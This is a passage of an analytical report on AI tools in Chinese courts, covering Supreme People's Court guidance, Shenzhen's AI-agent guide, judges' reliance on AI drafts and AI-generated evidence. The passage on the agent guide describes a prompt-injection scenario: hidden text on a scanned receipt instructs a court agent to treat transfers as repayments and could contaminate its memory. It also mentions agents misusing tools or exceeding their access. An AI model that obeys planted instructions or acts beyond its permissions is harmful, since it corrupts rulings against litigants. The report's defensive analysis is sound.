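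| Disclosure | Courts explain a tool's functions and limits and open it to official review | Litigants declare AI help when they submit papers |
| Sanctions | None of its own | Dismissal of invented claims, fines, detention, prosecution |

Under the two documents, a lawyer must tell the judge if a chatbot drafted a case-research report, but a judge need not tell the lawyer that a language model drafted the ruling. The documents are closer on responsibility. Si Yanli, the SPC official whom 刘 quotes, said that AI is only an auxiliary tool and that litigants cannot escape liability by blaming a hallucination. Article 5 applies the same idea to judges but sets no penalty of its own.

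### The guide to AI agents

The 2022 Opinions also predate the agents that Shenzhen introduced in 2026, which can act inside a court's computer system. In May 2026 the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data, Tsinghua University's internet justice institute and the University of Hong Kong's law faculty produced a guide to these agents. Meng and Liu, who drafted it, see agents as suited to repetitive work such as serving documents, entering information and answering simple queries. They set out four general principles and a "negative list" of four prohibitions, and leave room for experiments that respect both. They do not give a complete list of permitted tasks.

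The guide first addresses the risk that judges will gradually hand their job over to AI. A busy judge might type "generate the judgment" and skip the stages at which someone has to weigh the evidence and apply the law, or might hand those stages to a chain of agents, each working from the last one's output. The guide therefore prohibits courts from giving an agent any power to judge, approve or decide. Software should block requests to generate a judgment, along with "adjudication suggestions" and "one-click conclusions" that would replace a decision. When several agents work in sequence, the process must stop at each key decision until a person confirms it.

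The guide is stricter here than the 2022 Opinions, which permit help with decisions in every type of case as long as the judge treats the output as a reference. But it doesn't cover the sentencing programs that courts already use to suggest prison terms, unless those programs are agents. A court could therefore follow the guide and still use an old program to recommend 12 months for a theft, while its newest software could not recommend who should win a loan case.

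The second prohibition covers what goes into an agent. Mr Wu could submit a scanned receipt with faint text in the margin that instructs the agent to treat every transfer as a repayment. Meng and Liu point out that images and audio can carry such instructions past a filter that checks only ordinary text. If the agent has a long-term memory, the instruction could also affect the next borrower's case, an effect they call "chronic contamination". A lawyer's brief that cites an invented precedent could do similar damage, even without hostile intent.

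Courts should clean and check material before an AI agent uses it, take the law only from an approved database, and flag statutes and cases that look false. They should also keep the agent's memory of each case separate and clear it after each task.

The third prohibition is on unapproved tools. An agent can call outside software or write its own, and may then depart from legal procedure without anyone noticing. For example, it might serve papers electronically on someone who never gave the consent that the Civil Procedure Law requires. Under the guide, an agent may use only tools on an approved list. The court's technical and trial-management departments share responsibility for the list and must retest the tools regularly. The system must record every use.

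The last prohibition keeps an agent within its access limits. An agent with broad permissions could start an important procedure by mistake or open files from other cases, and its error could spread to other agents. An agent's access should therefore match the judge's permissions and the case at hand. If an agent gives malformed output, falls below a set level of confidence or takes too long, the system should pause it and everything that depends on it, then call in a person.

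The guide's language is strong, but its stated purpose is only to offer "reference and guidance", and it has no penalties. An intermediate court also cannot make rules for courts elsewhere. The court whose system the guide describes helped write it, so the guide is better evidence of what Shenzhen considers good practice than of what its software does. The guide's influence may still grow, because the SPC has built functions from Shenzhen's system into the national platform and some of the safeguards could spread with them.

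### One loan case from filing to judgment

Neither document sorts a judge's tasks into a single scheme. Applied together to Ms Lin's case, with the stricter rules of the guide for any agents, they would lead to roughly this division:

| Stage | Software may do it | Software may prepare it, but a person must check | Only the judge may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Check the upload for missing items | Choice of procedure; address for serving Mr Wu | Whether to refuse the claim |
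| Preparation | Sort and index the file | Summary; list of disputed issues | Whether to order more evidence |
| Hearing | Transcribe speech | Final transcript; suggested questions | What to ask and what to allow |
| Decision | Search for laws and similar cases | Comparison of amounts and dates; interest calculation | Whether the transfer was a loan, and who wins |
| Judgment | Correct the format | Draft reasons and citations | Whether to adopt and sign the text |
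| Afterwards | Archive the file | Asset search; deviation warning | Whether a disputed asset belongs to Mr Wu |

Article 9 lists the separation of simple and complex cases among routine tasks, but this sorting can determine whether the losing party can appeal. A claim for 50,000 yuan can be low enough for the small-claims procedure, which applies to simple money claims with little in dispute and allows no appeal. Software might choose that procedure because the sum is small and the file is short. A person should then notice that Mr Wu denies there was ever a loan, which makes the case a poor fit.

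Summaries carry a different risk, because they can leave out a message that could decide the case. Suppose page 40 of the chat record has a message from Ms Lin that reads "that settles what I owed you". If the summary omits it, a judge who reads only the summary has no reason to look for it. Meng and Liu insist on *qinlixing*, the principle that judges must deal with the evidence personally. In this case, the judge should at least read the bank record itself and the messages around the date of the transfer.

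Article 8 allows software to help with the "review" of evidence, while the guide warns against handing that review to an agent. The two are consistent if software only does checks that have a definite answer. For example, it can report that the bank record shows 50,000 yuan and the complaint 55,000. After hearing both sides, the judge has to decide whether the record is authentic and whether it proves a loan.

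Interest works much the same way. Once the judge has decided the rate and the starting date, a program can do the arithmetic more reliably than she can. If the parties dispute whether they agreed on interest at all, she has to decide that first.

In Shenzhen the model drafts the reasons for a judgment only after the judge has decided who wins. She must still check that each fact in the draft comes from the file, that each cited law exists and applies, and that the draft answers Mr Wu's main argument. The last check is needed because a model asked to justify a result may leave out the evidence against it.

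### When the judge signs the draft almost unchanged

Suppose the judge decides after the hearing that the transfer was a loan, asks the model to draft the reasons, checks them against the file, corrects a date and signs the judgment. She has probably complied with the 2022 Opinions, which permit AI drafting and set no minimum number of edits. Judges' assistants already draft judgments under a judge's guidance, and a judge who agrees with the draft can sign it.

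If she instead asks for the draft before she has made up her mind, finds it convincing and signs it without going back to the evidence, the software has done the work that Article 5 leaves to her. The judgment could be word for word the same as if she had decided the case herself, so a reader could not tell from the text whether she had.

Computer records might show the difference. The Shenzhen system logs each operation, and Meng and Liu want systems to record the judge's decisions as she makes them. A log could show that she entered the result before the draft existed, or that she signed a ten-page judgment 40 seconds after it appeared. A required click on a confirmation button is weaker evidence, because she could click it without reading anything.

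A judge can ask a human assistant why a draft leaves out a message, and the assistant can go back to the file and explain. A language model will also produce an answer, but that answer may not reflect how the model wrote the draft.

Zheng Xi argues that technology firms have become more than suppliers, because in substance they process data, control procedures and take part in judging. Zheng would restrict them to "limited participation" under supervision. That limit is hard to maintain if judges routinely adopt AI drafts whose style and emphasis depend largely on how a firm trained its model.

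The rules on judges' conduct are less demanding than Article 5 might suggest. Under the SPC's 2015 rules on judicial responsibility, judges are responsible for life for the quality of their cases. But liability for unlawful judging requires an intentional breach of the law, or gross negligence that leads to a wrong judgment with serious consequences. An error involving 50,000 yuan that a higher court soon corrects would rarely meet that standard. Signing an unread draft looks like gross negligence, but the 2015 rules predate these tools and do not address it.

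A judge might also object that nobody taught her how the software fails. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes training on AI in Chinese criminal justice as neither mandatory nor systematic. If the same is true of training for civil judges, courts are holding them responsible for a tool without making sure they know its weaknesses.

### Whether Mr Wu could find out, and whether he could appeal

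Mr Wu would probably not learn how the judge wrote the ruling. The 2022 Opinions do not require the judgment to mention AI. His lawyer can inspect the main case file, which contains the pleadings, the evidence and the hearing record, but SPC rules from 2002 keep the internal file closed to litigants' representatives. Drafts and software logs would most likely count as internal. He cannot use China's rules on open government information either, because they apply to administrative bodies, not courts. His best chance of finding out is a visible mistake in the ruling, such as a citation to a nonexistent law or a paragraph about someone else's loan.

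Even if he found out, AI drafting is not a ground of appeal in itself. An appeal court can change a judgment that has the facts or the law wrong, and can send a case back for a serious breach of procedure. The SPC's interpretation of the Civil Procedure Law gives four examples of such a breach:

- The court was not lawfully composed.
- A judge who should have withdrawn did not.
- A party without legal capacity had no legal representative.
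- The court unlawfully denied a party the right to argue.

Mr Wu would usually do better to challenge the result than to stretch the first example and argue that a machine had decided his case. The obvious reply to that argument is that a properly appointed judge heard the case and signed the judgment. If the draft left out the message on page 40, he can argue that the court got the facts wrong, and he doesn't need to prove who or what overlooked it.

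His position is stronger if the software introduced a fact that neither side had raised. Suppose the court's system reports that five other lenders are suing him, and the judge relies on this to doubt his story without mentioning it at the hearing. He has no chance to challenge the information, so the judge should not base a finding on it. The same would be true if a clerk had found the other lawsuits.

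He might also turn to the Personal Information Protection Law, which applies to state bodies and lets people refuse a decision with a major effect on them if an automated system alone made it. Article 2 of the 2026 Opinions likewise calls on courts to protect people's right to know and to choose in automated decision-making, though in a passage about how to decide AI disputes. It would be difficult to show that the system alone made the decision, because the judge's signature suggests that a person did and the court holds the logs that might prove otherwise.

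### Should courts have to tell the parties?

Speakers raised this question in September 2026 at an SPC seminar in Shanghai for the court's international commercial experts. Nairobi Law Monthly reports that Huang Meiling, of the International Institute for the Unification of Private Law, wanted courts to tell parties about AI's role in their case and let them challenge inaccurate or unreliable output. Wu Jinshui, president of the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court, also called for algorithmic transparency and said that AI should never replace judges.

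John Thomas, who heads Qatar's international court, questioned how far court documents and judgments should disclose the use of AI. He suggested international standards for arbitration so that losing parties could not use AI as an excuse to resist enforcement. Courts have a similar reason to be cautious about disclosure, because if every judgment listed the AI software used to prepare it, some losing parties would appeal over the software even when the ruling was sound.

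That risk seems manageable if the duty is narrow. A lawyer doesn't need notice that a program sorted the file, but would want to know that a model drafted the reasons, and to see any new fact the software found in time to answer it. Huang's second demand therefore matters more than the first, at least if the chance to challenge comes before judgment.

Such a duty would fit naturally in the SPC's planned opinions on AI-assisted trials. The opinions could, for example, require a note in the main case file whenever AI drafts the reasons for a judgment. Mr Wu's lawyer could then read the note within the 15 days allowed for an appeal and know which paragraphs to check first.

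## How well the courts' AI tools work, and how far judges rely on them

Article 5 of the 2022 Opinions leaves judges to catch the software's mistakes. Chinese courts have published many figures on the time their tools save, but much less information on whether judges catch those mistakes. Two of the most useful controlled studies of AI in courts come from Pakistan and Los Angeles, so they are only indirect evidence about China.

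### What the efficiency figures leave out

Some of the largest reported time savings come from the Hainan High People's Court, whose software extracts key facts from case files and helps draft judgments. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, the court takes over 50 percent less time to produce judgments, 70 percent less for written judgments, and up to 90 percent less to draft procedural documents. The School does not explain how the first two figures differ or how the court timed the work.

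Figures for drafting time may also leave out the time judges spend checking drafts. Suppose a judgment that once took ten hours to draft now takes three. A judge who then spends four hours checking the draft against the file saves three hours in total, while a judge who signs it unread saves seven. If courts were compared by total hours saved, a court where nobody checked the drafts would look the most efficient.

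In the first three months of Shenzhen's AI system, July to September 2024, the city's courts resolved 87,000 civil and commercial cases, up 31 percent, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Each judge resolved 49 a month, up 48.5 percent from 33. If both increases use the same baseline, about 12 percent fewer judges were handling these cases, so staffing changes may explain part of the rise per judge. Many judges also resisted the system at first, so the software alone is unlikely to have caused such a large increase in three months.

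The size of the annual increase also depends on the baseline. Judges at the Shenzhen court averaged 744 cases each in 2025, up 249 from about 495 in 2024, so William Zheng reports a 50 percent increase. But the Chinese Academy of Engineering puts the usual load at nearly 600 cases per judge a year, and 744 is about 24 percent above that. One source may be counting cases received and the other cases closed.

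None of these figures covers errors. A better measure would be how often higher courts change judgments that began as AI drafts, compared with similar judgments that people drafted.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial in Pakistan that came closer to this. The researchers randomly divided 1,559 trial judges from 118 courts into three groups. One group received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. Another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the control group took only the general course. In districts with median exposure to judges who had both JudgeGPT and the training in how to use it, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 percent. Appeals fell slightly.

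The gain is much smaller than Shenzhen's, but the comparison is rough because only some of the judges in each Pakistani district had the tool, and Shenzhen's system covers more of a judge's work. The fall in appeals is reassuring but doesn't prove that judges caught the software's errors, because a borrower who can't afford a lawyer may accept a wrong ruling.

Judges who had the specific training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those who had the general course. They also used it more for improving and summarising text, and less for open-ended legal questions, where false answers are more likely and harder to check. Chinese criminal courts have no systematic training of this kind and may be missing a fairly cheap safeguard.

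### Liu and Li's study of Shenzhen judges

The most direct evidence on Chinese judges comes from Liu Zhuang and Li Xueyao's *How do judges use large language models?*, which combines a case study of the Shenzhen court with an experiment on real judges. Liu and Li expect judges to keep deciding the case before the model drafts the reasons, because judges remain accountable for the ruling.

Liu and Li draw on behavioural science to describe the risk that an AI draft will strengthen what the judge already believes. Critics of court AI usually worry instead that judges will follow the machine. In Ms Lin's case, the judge might leave the hearing thinking that the transfer was probably a loan. If the judge had to write the reasons herself, she might notice that they don't fit Ms Lin's message "that settles what I owed you". If the model produces three fluent pages in favour of a loan, the judge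 may take them as confirmation, although the model only generated reasons for the result she had given it.

The experiment produced mixed evidence for this effect, so the risk is plausible but not established. The case study also covers only one court, soon after it introduced the system. Judges who know they are taking part in a study may check drafts more carefully than they normally would with hundreds of cases waiting.

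In their guide to AI agents, Meng and Liu warn against delegating too much but give no figures on how often it happens. A stronger experiment than the Shenzhen one would give judges a realistic file and plant an error in some of the drafts, such as a repealed article or a missing message. Some judges would receive the draft before deciding the case, some afterwards, and some not at all. The share of errors each group caught would show whether deciding first protects a judge from the draft's errors or only makes her more confident.

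### Whether citations help people check

The Los Angeles study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), measured how accurately people review a case with help from an AI assistant. The researchers built the assistant for debt cases in which the defendant has not responded and the creditor asks to win by default. It checks seven requirements, such as whether the creditor sued in time, and highlights the passages in the court papers that support each recommendation.

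In a controlled experiment, 66 law students reviewed such cases with or without the assistant. Those who had it were 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 percent faster. They gained most on requirements that called for a long search through the documents, where they made up to 62 percent fewer errors.

The highlighted passages probably explain some of this success. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's free-form explanations made people more likely to accept its mistakes, while explanations that pointed to evidence could reduce the problem. They also describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which highlighting the important parts of a legal complaint cut 206 law students' working time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Shenzhen's system provides both summaries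 and citations that judges can trace, and this evidence suggests the citations are more valuable.

The students had more time than the Los Angeles court's staff, who spend about four minutes on each case. They were also checking requirements that mostly have a definite answer, in cases where only one side had given an account. Ms Lin's judge has to choose between two accounts of the same transfer, so a highlighted bank record would help the judge less.

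### How well models draft Chinese judgments

Other researchers test the models without a judge, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. On LawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark, models were good at predicting defendants' sentences and calculating criminal damages. Sprick reports that they did much worse at citing the right article of a law or applying it accurately.

LawBench includes questions from China's state judicial examinations, so its scores partly reflect knowledge of official doctrine. One question asks which phrase is not part of the "socialist rule of law", and the correct answer is "openness and fairness". No LawBench results are available for Faxin, the SPC's own model, and Sprick says it is unclear how the SPC tested it.

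LawBench is also at least two years old, and models have improved a great deal since then. Newer benchmarks set harder tasks. *JuDGE* (2025) requires a model to write an entire judgment from a description of the facts, but covers only criminal cases. In *ChJGBench*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to 1,650 civil, 1,022 criminal and 790 administrative judgments from 2019 to 2024. They gave each model the background and the court's findings of fact, had it write the reasoning and the ruling, and compared the result with the court's own text.

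A draft can look right and still contain a decisive error, so they scored legal content instead of similar wording. The score for cited laws, for example, counts only exact matches of statute and article number. It falls when the draft omits an article that the court cited, and also when it adds one that the court did not. For sums of money, the basic formula is

score = 1 − (difference between the two amounts ÷ the larger amount)

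If the court ordered Mr Wu to pay Ms Lin 50,000 yuan and the model wrote 45,000, the draft would score 0.9, even though Ms Lin would lose 5,000 yuan. Drafts with a good average score can therefore still contain mistakes that matter to the parties.

The models generally did better on criminal cases than on civil and administrative ones, which remained difficult. Models with special legal training did not consistently outperform general ones, so the SPC cannot assume that Faxin drafts better judgments because it was trained on more legal text. The results also suggest that judges should take particular care with civil drafts, which include the loan disputes that make up much of their work.

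*ChJGBench* probably makes the job too easy in one way, because it gives the model facts that a judge has already found. The test would not show whether the model could spot the important message on page 40 of Ms Lin's chat record. It probably also makes the job too hard in another way, because it deliberately includes more of the rarer types of case. A model might do better on an ordinary caseload full of simple loans. The scoring method also treats the original judgment as correct, so a model would gain marks for repeating a court's mistake.

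Some developers are trying to make the software follow a judge's working method more closely. According to *JUSTICE* (2026), most drafting systems go straight from finding legal sources to writing, and skip the stage at which a judge reaches a preliminary decision. Adding that stage produced better judgments than the strongest existing methods. This supports Shenzhen's practice of deciding before drafting. But in *JUSTICE* a language model also makes the preliminary decision, so a court that copied the method unchanged would hand over the step that Article 5 reserves for the judge.

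### The debate before language models

Scholars debated court software well before it could write a judgment. Papagianneas's 2022 review of Chinese scholarship, *Towards Smarter and Fairer Justice?*, found that the debate centred on efficiency, consistency, transparency and supervision, and judicial fairness. A later dissertation, *Smart courts, smart justice?*, traces the courts' enthusiasm to an ideological belief that automation can turn the administration of justice into a real science. The China Story's *Smart Courts* was more sceptical and called technology almost a "cheat code" for avoiding slow structural reform.

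Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021) warned in *Automating Fairness?* that the growing interest in governing by algorithm could be connected with attacks on judicial authority around the world. A court may present software as a way to make rulings fairer while using it to reduce the freedom of individual judges.

Defenders of the courts' technology could cite a 2020 study in which Benjamin Chen and Zhiyu Li surveyed roughly 1,000 internet users and interviewed more than 100 people seeking legal aid. Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China* summarises their conclusion that technology was helping courts with their backlogs and giving litigants cheaper options. The survey and interviews are good evidence of how people saw the new courts. They are weaker evidence on backlogs, which litigants cannot observe directly, and provide little evidence on whether the rulings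 were right.

The two sides may also mean different things by "reliable". *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) compares Chinese courts with those of the United States, Britain and Australia. In the common law countries, reliability means accuracy in the individual case, which the opposing lawyers test. Chinese courts look more at reliability across the whole system, under central oversight. Software that makes 1,000 theft sentences more consistent could meet the Chinese standard even if it made ten of them worse.

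Since 2021 the software has moved from suggesting cases and criminal sentences to drafting the court's reasons. The SPC has also begun to replace separate local systems with a national platform, so a flaw in one model could affect courts across the country. The older arguments still apply, but it now matters more whether judges read the drafts properly.

### Deference to the software

Zheng Xi argues that AI tools seem scientifically neutral, which makes them hard to contradict. A judge who sees a suggested result first may also stay close to it without realising, which psychologists call anchoring. Sprick adds that judges may find it comforting to share responsibility with a machine, especially in politically sensitive cases. They might feel this comfort even though the 2022 Opinions leave all of the responsibility with the judge.

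Judges can ignore the tools, and many have. Zheng Xi spoke to grassroots judges who complained that their court's system was unintelligent and unpleasant to use, and some refused to use it. Judges are unlikely to defer to software they consider useless, but they may defer more as it improves. A judge who has just read 50 sound drafts is more likely to skim the next than one who finds a mistake in every second draft.

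Human reviewers also miss errors when they work without AI. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. In 4 percent, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, and in 10 percent the creditor should have received less. A tool that leads judges into some errors could still make a court more accurate if it prevents more errors than it causes. The Los Angeles results support this for checks with definite answers, but not for deciding whether Ms Lin or Mr Wu is telling the truth.

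Zheng Xi recommends training judges to recognise anchoring and to understand the tools' flaws. Training would help, but the timing of the software's suggestion probably matters more. If judges record a provisional view before they see the suggestion, it cannot anchor that view. The suggestion could still reinforce the view, as Liu and Li fear, so the system might then show the judge the strongest argument for the other side.

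### Warnings about unusual sentences

Deviation warnings put more direct pressure on judges, because a superior may see them. Zheng Xi expects judges to hesitate before departing from the software's prediction, even when they have a good reason. For example, a thief may have taken money that the victim needed for an operation, and the software may have no category for that. Ji made a similar point about the early sentencing programs, which limited arbitrary decisions but could also exclude local knowledge and the circumstances of a particular case.

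Defenders say the warnings protect defendants. They argue that two people who commit nearly the same theft should not receive very different sentences because one judge is harsher, and that a defendant cannot easily discover the difference. Ji acknowledges that such differences helped damage public confidence in the courts.

Both arguments depend on what judges do after a warning. The Blavatnik School of Government describes how the Jiangsu system triggers a warning but gives no figures on how often judges then change the sentence or whether the changes are improvements. Courts could reduce the pressure on judges by showing them the warning first and asking for a short explanation, so that their superiors see the reasons along with the number.

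### Learning from past judgments

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested language models in the role of judge and found that bias was more pronounced for demographic characteristics than for others. More accurate predictions were also associated with greater bias. This may be because a model that predicts courts' decisions well has also learned the courts' prejudices from past judgments. If so, developers cannot rely on higher accuracy to make their models fairer.

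AI drafting could make the problem worse over time. If judges sign AI drafts almost unchanged and the SPC adds those judgments to its databases, later models will be trained partly on the output of earlier ones. An argument that one model often produced could then look like the settled view of hundreds of judges.

Senior judges acknowledge the risk. Yoo (2025), in *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*, reports that the SPC's Liu Guixiang warned about bias, lack of transparency and leaks of private information. The best answer to the criticism is that software is easier to test than a person. Researchers can run the same case 1,000 times and change only the defendant's sex, which they could never do with a human judge.

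The Los Angeles team similarly changed defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender, and found no meaningful difference in the assistant's accuracy. They also asked trained law students to relabel the cases, because the court's own decisions might contain errors. Chinese courts could do the same with a sample of loan judgments, although relabelling thousands of cases would take up some of the time the software is supposed to save.

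### The companies behind the tools

Zheng Xi is mainly concerned about the influence of private suppliers. At a court in Hefei's high-tech zone, iFlytek helped set up a centre that serves documents electronically, schedules hearings and produces transcripts for many cases at once. These jobs are routine, but whoever runs them has some control over the pace of a lawsuit. Suppliers may also handle confidential material, including records of judges' private deliberations.

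The company that supplies the program never appears in court, which is a problem for litigants. A defendant cannot question a program whose assessment of the evidence counts against him, and the supplier may treat its algorithm and data as trade secrets. A company could also design a product to favour its own interests, though Zheng Xi raises this as a possibility and gives no Chinese example. Bad software and corrupt procurement are more ordinary dangers, and both waste public money.

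Courts reply that they cannot manage without the companies. Zheng Xi agrees but proposes limits. Judges would send technical requests through a court department instead of contacting suppliers directly. No company would have exclusive rights, and courts could drop a supplier whose product failed. Decisions on guilt in criminal cases and on the legality of government action would be off limits. If an algorithm seriously affected someone's rights, that person could inspect the relevant details under a confidentiality agreement.

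The SPC's national systems may make local courts less dependent on their own suppliers, but these systems still involve companies. According to Sprick, the investors in Modelbest, which helped build Faxin, include Huawei, the Beijing and Shenzhen city governments, and the state-owned liquor maker Kweichow Moutai. City governments are also parties to court cases, for example when a resident challenges a demolition order. Their investment is a good reason for outside testing, though it does not show that anyone has altered the model.

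A single national supplier would also be hard to replace. Worledge and colleagues call this technological lock-in and say their own project has not solved it. A court that relies on software has to get the program changed whenever its reading of the law changes. Some Los Angeles judges, for example, were considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules. If the SPC revised its private lending rules, judges might keep receiving drafts based on the old ones until the supplier updated the software.

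Zheng Xi's proposals are less convincing on liability. Technical standards would set an acceptable error rate, and a company that met the standard could use that as a defence. Some allowance is reasonable because no language model is perfect, but the judge who signs the draft gets none for the errors she was supposed to catch. Courts that accept a known error rate from a supplier should at least tell judges what it is and give them enough time to look for mistakes.

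## Submitting and testing evidence that AI made or may have altered

Litigants use AI too, and submit some of its output as evidence. Suppose Ms Lin submits a machine translation of an English contract and names the program that made it. The judge has to decide whether the translation is accurate. If she plays a recording in which Mr Wu admits the debt, and he says a voice generator made it, the judge has to decide whether the conversation took place.

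*Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) calls the first kind of evidence acknowledged and the second unacknowledged. The paper is about American courts, but the distinction works equally well in China because it depends on what the parties disagree about. An item can move from one group to the other. For example, Ms Lin might submit a photograph as an ordinary picture, then admit at the hearing that she had sharpened it with AI.

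### What the 2026 Opinions add

Besides the judge's duties under Article 17, the procedural articles of the 2026 Opinions cover the review of evidence and the improper use of AI to gather it, according to the SPC's official release. At the press conference, Si Yanli added that litigants must check the evidence they file and make sure it is true and accurate, as 刘 reports.

Litigants must also declare any help from AI, but this duty may not extend to evidence. Si said it covers court papers, case-research reports and similar materials, and the checks she listed concern laws, judicial interpretations and cases. An AI-enhanced photograph doesn't fit that description well. A careful lawyer would declare the enhancement anyway, because a judge who discovers it later will probably trust the lawyer's other exhibits less.

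Neither the release nor Si's answers mention a new test of authenticity, a presumption about AI material or an approved detection tool. 人民法院报 acknowledges that AI has made evidence much harder to review, but its account of the new rules doesn't mention any of these either. Judges therefore still depend on two older texts, the SPC's 2019 provisions on civil evidence and its 2021 rules on online litigation. Both are judicial interpretations, so a judgment can cite them as its legal basis.

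### When a party openly offers AI output

A translation is usually the easiest AI output to check, because the judge can compare it with the original. The 2019 provisions require a Chinese translation of any foreign-language document. If the parties to a case with a foreign element dispute the translation, they must jointly appoint a translation agency, and the court chooses one if they can't agree. A machine translation can therefore save money when nobody objects to it, but it won't settle a dispute over whether an English word meant "loan" or "payment".

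Enhanced images are riskier because a program that sharpens a blurred face fills in missing detail with what usually appears in similar pictures. The result may show a scar that the camera never recorded. Ms Lin should submit the original image with the enhanced one, name the program and explain what it changed. The judge can then use the enhanced version as a guide to the original and ignore any detail that appears only there.

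An AI analysis is harder to place among the eight kinds of evidence. Suppose Ms Lin gives a chatbot 3,000 messages and gets back the conclusion that Mr Wu regarded the money as a loan. The file is electronic data, but its content is an opinion. It can't count as a forensic appraisal, because no qualified person has signed it and nobody can answer questions about it at the hearing. If she hires an engineer who uses AI and signs the report, the 2019 provisions treat it as an opinion that one side commissioned. Mr Wu can ask for a court-ordered appraisal, and the court must allow it if he has sufficient evidence or reasons to rebut the report.

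He should also ask how many times she ran the analysis. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so she could run it 20 times and submit the only answer that helps her. Si listed presenting results selectively and feeding a model particular instructions among the methods people use to invent facts for a false lawsuit. The best protection is a full record of the prompts, the model version, the settings and every answer.

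Courts can test some of this evidence themselves. In one of the Beijing Internet Court's eight AI cases from September 2025, a man surnamed Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman. An inspection in court showed that changing individual prompts or settings produced a different picture. This supported Li's claim that his choices had shaped the image, and the court held that copyright law protected it.

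An inspection can't replace missing records. In another dispute, over an AI picture of a cat pendant, the same court refused to accept the claimant's later reconstruction as proof of how he had made the original. This seems right, since a person who had copied the picture could also have experimented until something similar appeared. Anyone who expects to rely on AI output should therefore save the records when they generate it. By the hearing, the company may have changed or withdrawn the model.

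In the United States, proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would allow courts to admit certain machine output only if the party offering it shows that the output rests on sufficient facts, that the method is reliable, and that the system applied it reliably to the case. The rule would apply when the party offers the output without an expert and the same opinion from a human witness would have to meet the standard for expert evidence. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. The rule can't take effect before December 2027 because of the steps that remain, including review by the Supreme Court and Congress.

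Chinese law has no comparable admissibility test for AI output, and judges consider its reliability when they weigh the evidence as a whole. Such a test is partly meant to protect jurors. *AI-generated evidence*, a guide from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) in the United States, warns that AI material can unfairly sway them. That reason doesn't apply in an ordinary Chinese civil case, because the judge who would exclude the material also decides the facts and sees it either way. But without such a test, Ms Lin can't tell in advance what she must show for a court to rely on an AI analysis.

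### How the material was obtained

An accurate AI report can still fail the test of legality. Suppose Ms Lin uses an AI agent to combine Mr Wu's phone number, online accounts and social media posts, and the agent works out that he is being treated for a gambling addiction. Under Article 5 of the 2026 Opinions, prying into someone's private life by analysing public information with AI infringes privacy. The article also covers using AI to film or eavesdrop on private spaces and activities.

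The court wouldn't have to reject the report, because not every invasion of privacy is serious enough to exclude evidence. But Article 5 makes it harder for Ms Lin to argue that she only used what was already online. By contrast, Chinese courts would generally accept a recording of her own phone call with Mr Wu, even if he didn't know she was recording it.

*Study on the Legality Review Rules for Artificial Intelligence Evidence in Criminal Procedure* finds that reviews of AI evidence in criminal cases often stress relevance and objectivity but neglect legality. It proposes that courts examine the source of the material, the process and the result, and that they must exclude evidence with some defects but may decide whether to exclude evidence with others. Civil courts could use the same three-stage check. In a loan dispute, for example, an AI analysis may draw on lawfully obtained messages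 and still expose private facts unrelated to the loan.

### The seven factors for electronic data

When evidence is suspected to be fake, the judge starts with the original. The 2019 provisions require a party to produce the original of electronic data. An identical copy made by the person who created the data, or a printout taken directly from the data, counts as an original. For a disputed recording, it's still much better to bring the phone, because a copy may have lost information that an examiner needs.

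Article 93 of the provisions then lists seven factors for judging whether electronic data is authentic. Applied to a recording on Ms Lin's phone, they lead to questions such as these:

| Factor | Question about the recording |
|---|---|
| Complete and reliable hardware and software | Do the phone and its recording app produce dependable files? |
| Normal operation | Was the phone working properly, and if not, did the fault affect the file? |
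| Means of detecting and preventing errors | Would the system reveal a damaged or altered file? |
| Complete storage, transmission and extraction, by reliable methods | Is this the whole call, and how did the file reach the court? |
| Creation in the normal course of dealings | Did she record it during an ordinary call, or does it first appear just before the lawsuit? |
| A suitable person to store, send or extract it | Did she copy the file herself, or did a neutral specialist do it? |
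| Anything else that affects integrity and reliability | Does the file carry an AI label or signs of synthesis? |

The first three factors suit a bank's payment log, where a faulty computer could record the wrong sum. They are much less useful against a deepfake, because somebody could make a false recording on a laptop and copy it to a phone that works perfectly. For a possible deepfake, the judge should concentrate on where the file came from and who handled it. The NCSC guide gives American judges similar advice, with questions about the source, the chain of custody (the record of who held an item and when) and the metadata (information stored in a file about its creation and format).

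Article 93 also allows the court to order an appraisal or an inspection if it considers one necessary. An inspection can be as simple as opening the phone in the courtroom and checking whether the file is where the recording app normally saves it.

### When the court may presume that data is authentic

Article 94 provides a shortcut. The court may accept electronic data as authentic, unless there is enough evidence to rebut it, in any of five situations:

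- The data harms the party who submitted or kept it.
- A neutral platform that recorded and stored the data supplies or confirms it.
- The data arose in normal business activity.
- Someone kept it under archive procedures.
- The parties had agreed on how to store, send or extract it.

If a notary has certified the content, the court must accept it as authentic unless contrary evidence is strong enough to overturn the certificate. The parties still need to read what the notary certified. A certificate may show that Ms Lin's phone held a certain file on 5 May and that the notary heard it played, without showing that Mr Wu was the speaker.

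These presumptions help more with records about a conversation than with what was said. The phone company is neutral and can confirm that the two spoke for four minutes on a particular evening, but it normally has no copy of what they said. But if the same recording is also found on Mr Wu's phone, the first presumption applies to his copy, and he'll find it very hard to argue that the recording is fake.

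Genuine data can also prove less than a party claims. In a copyright case in *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook from Beijing's city authorities, a video company produced upload records to show that its users had supplied a television drama shown on car screens. The court said that even if the records were genuine, they were only initial evidence that the video might have come from users. The car app showed no upload function or uploader's name, so the court held that the company had very probably supplied the drama itself.

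### What a blockchain record proves

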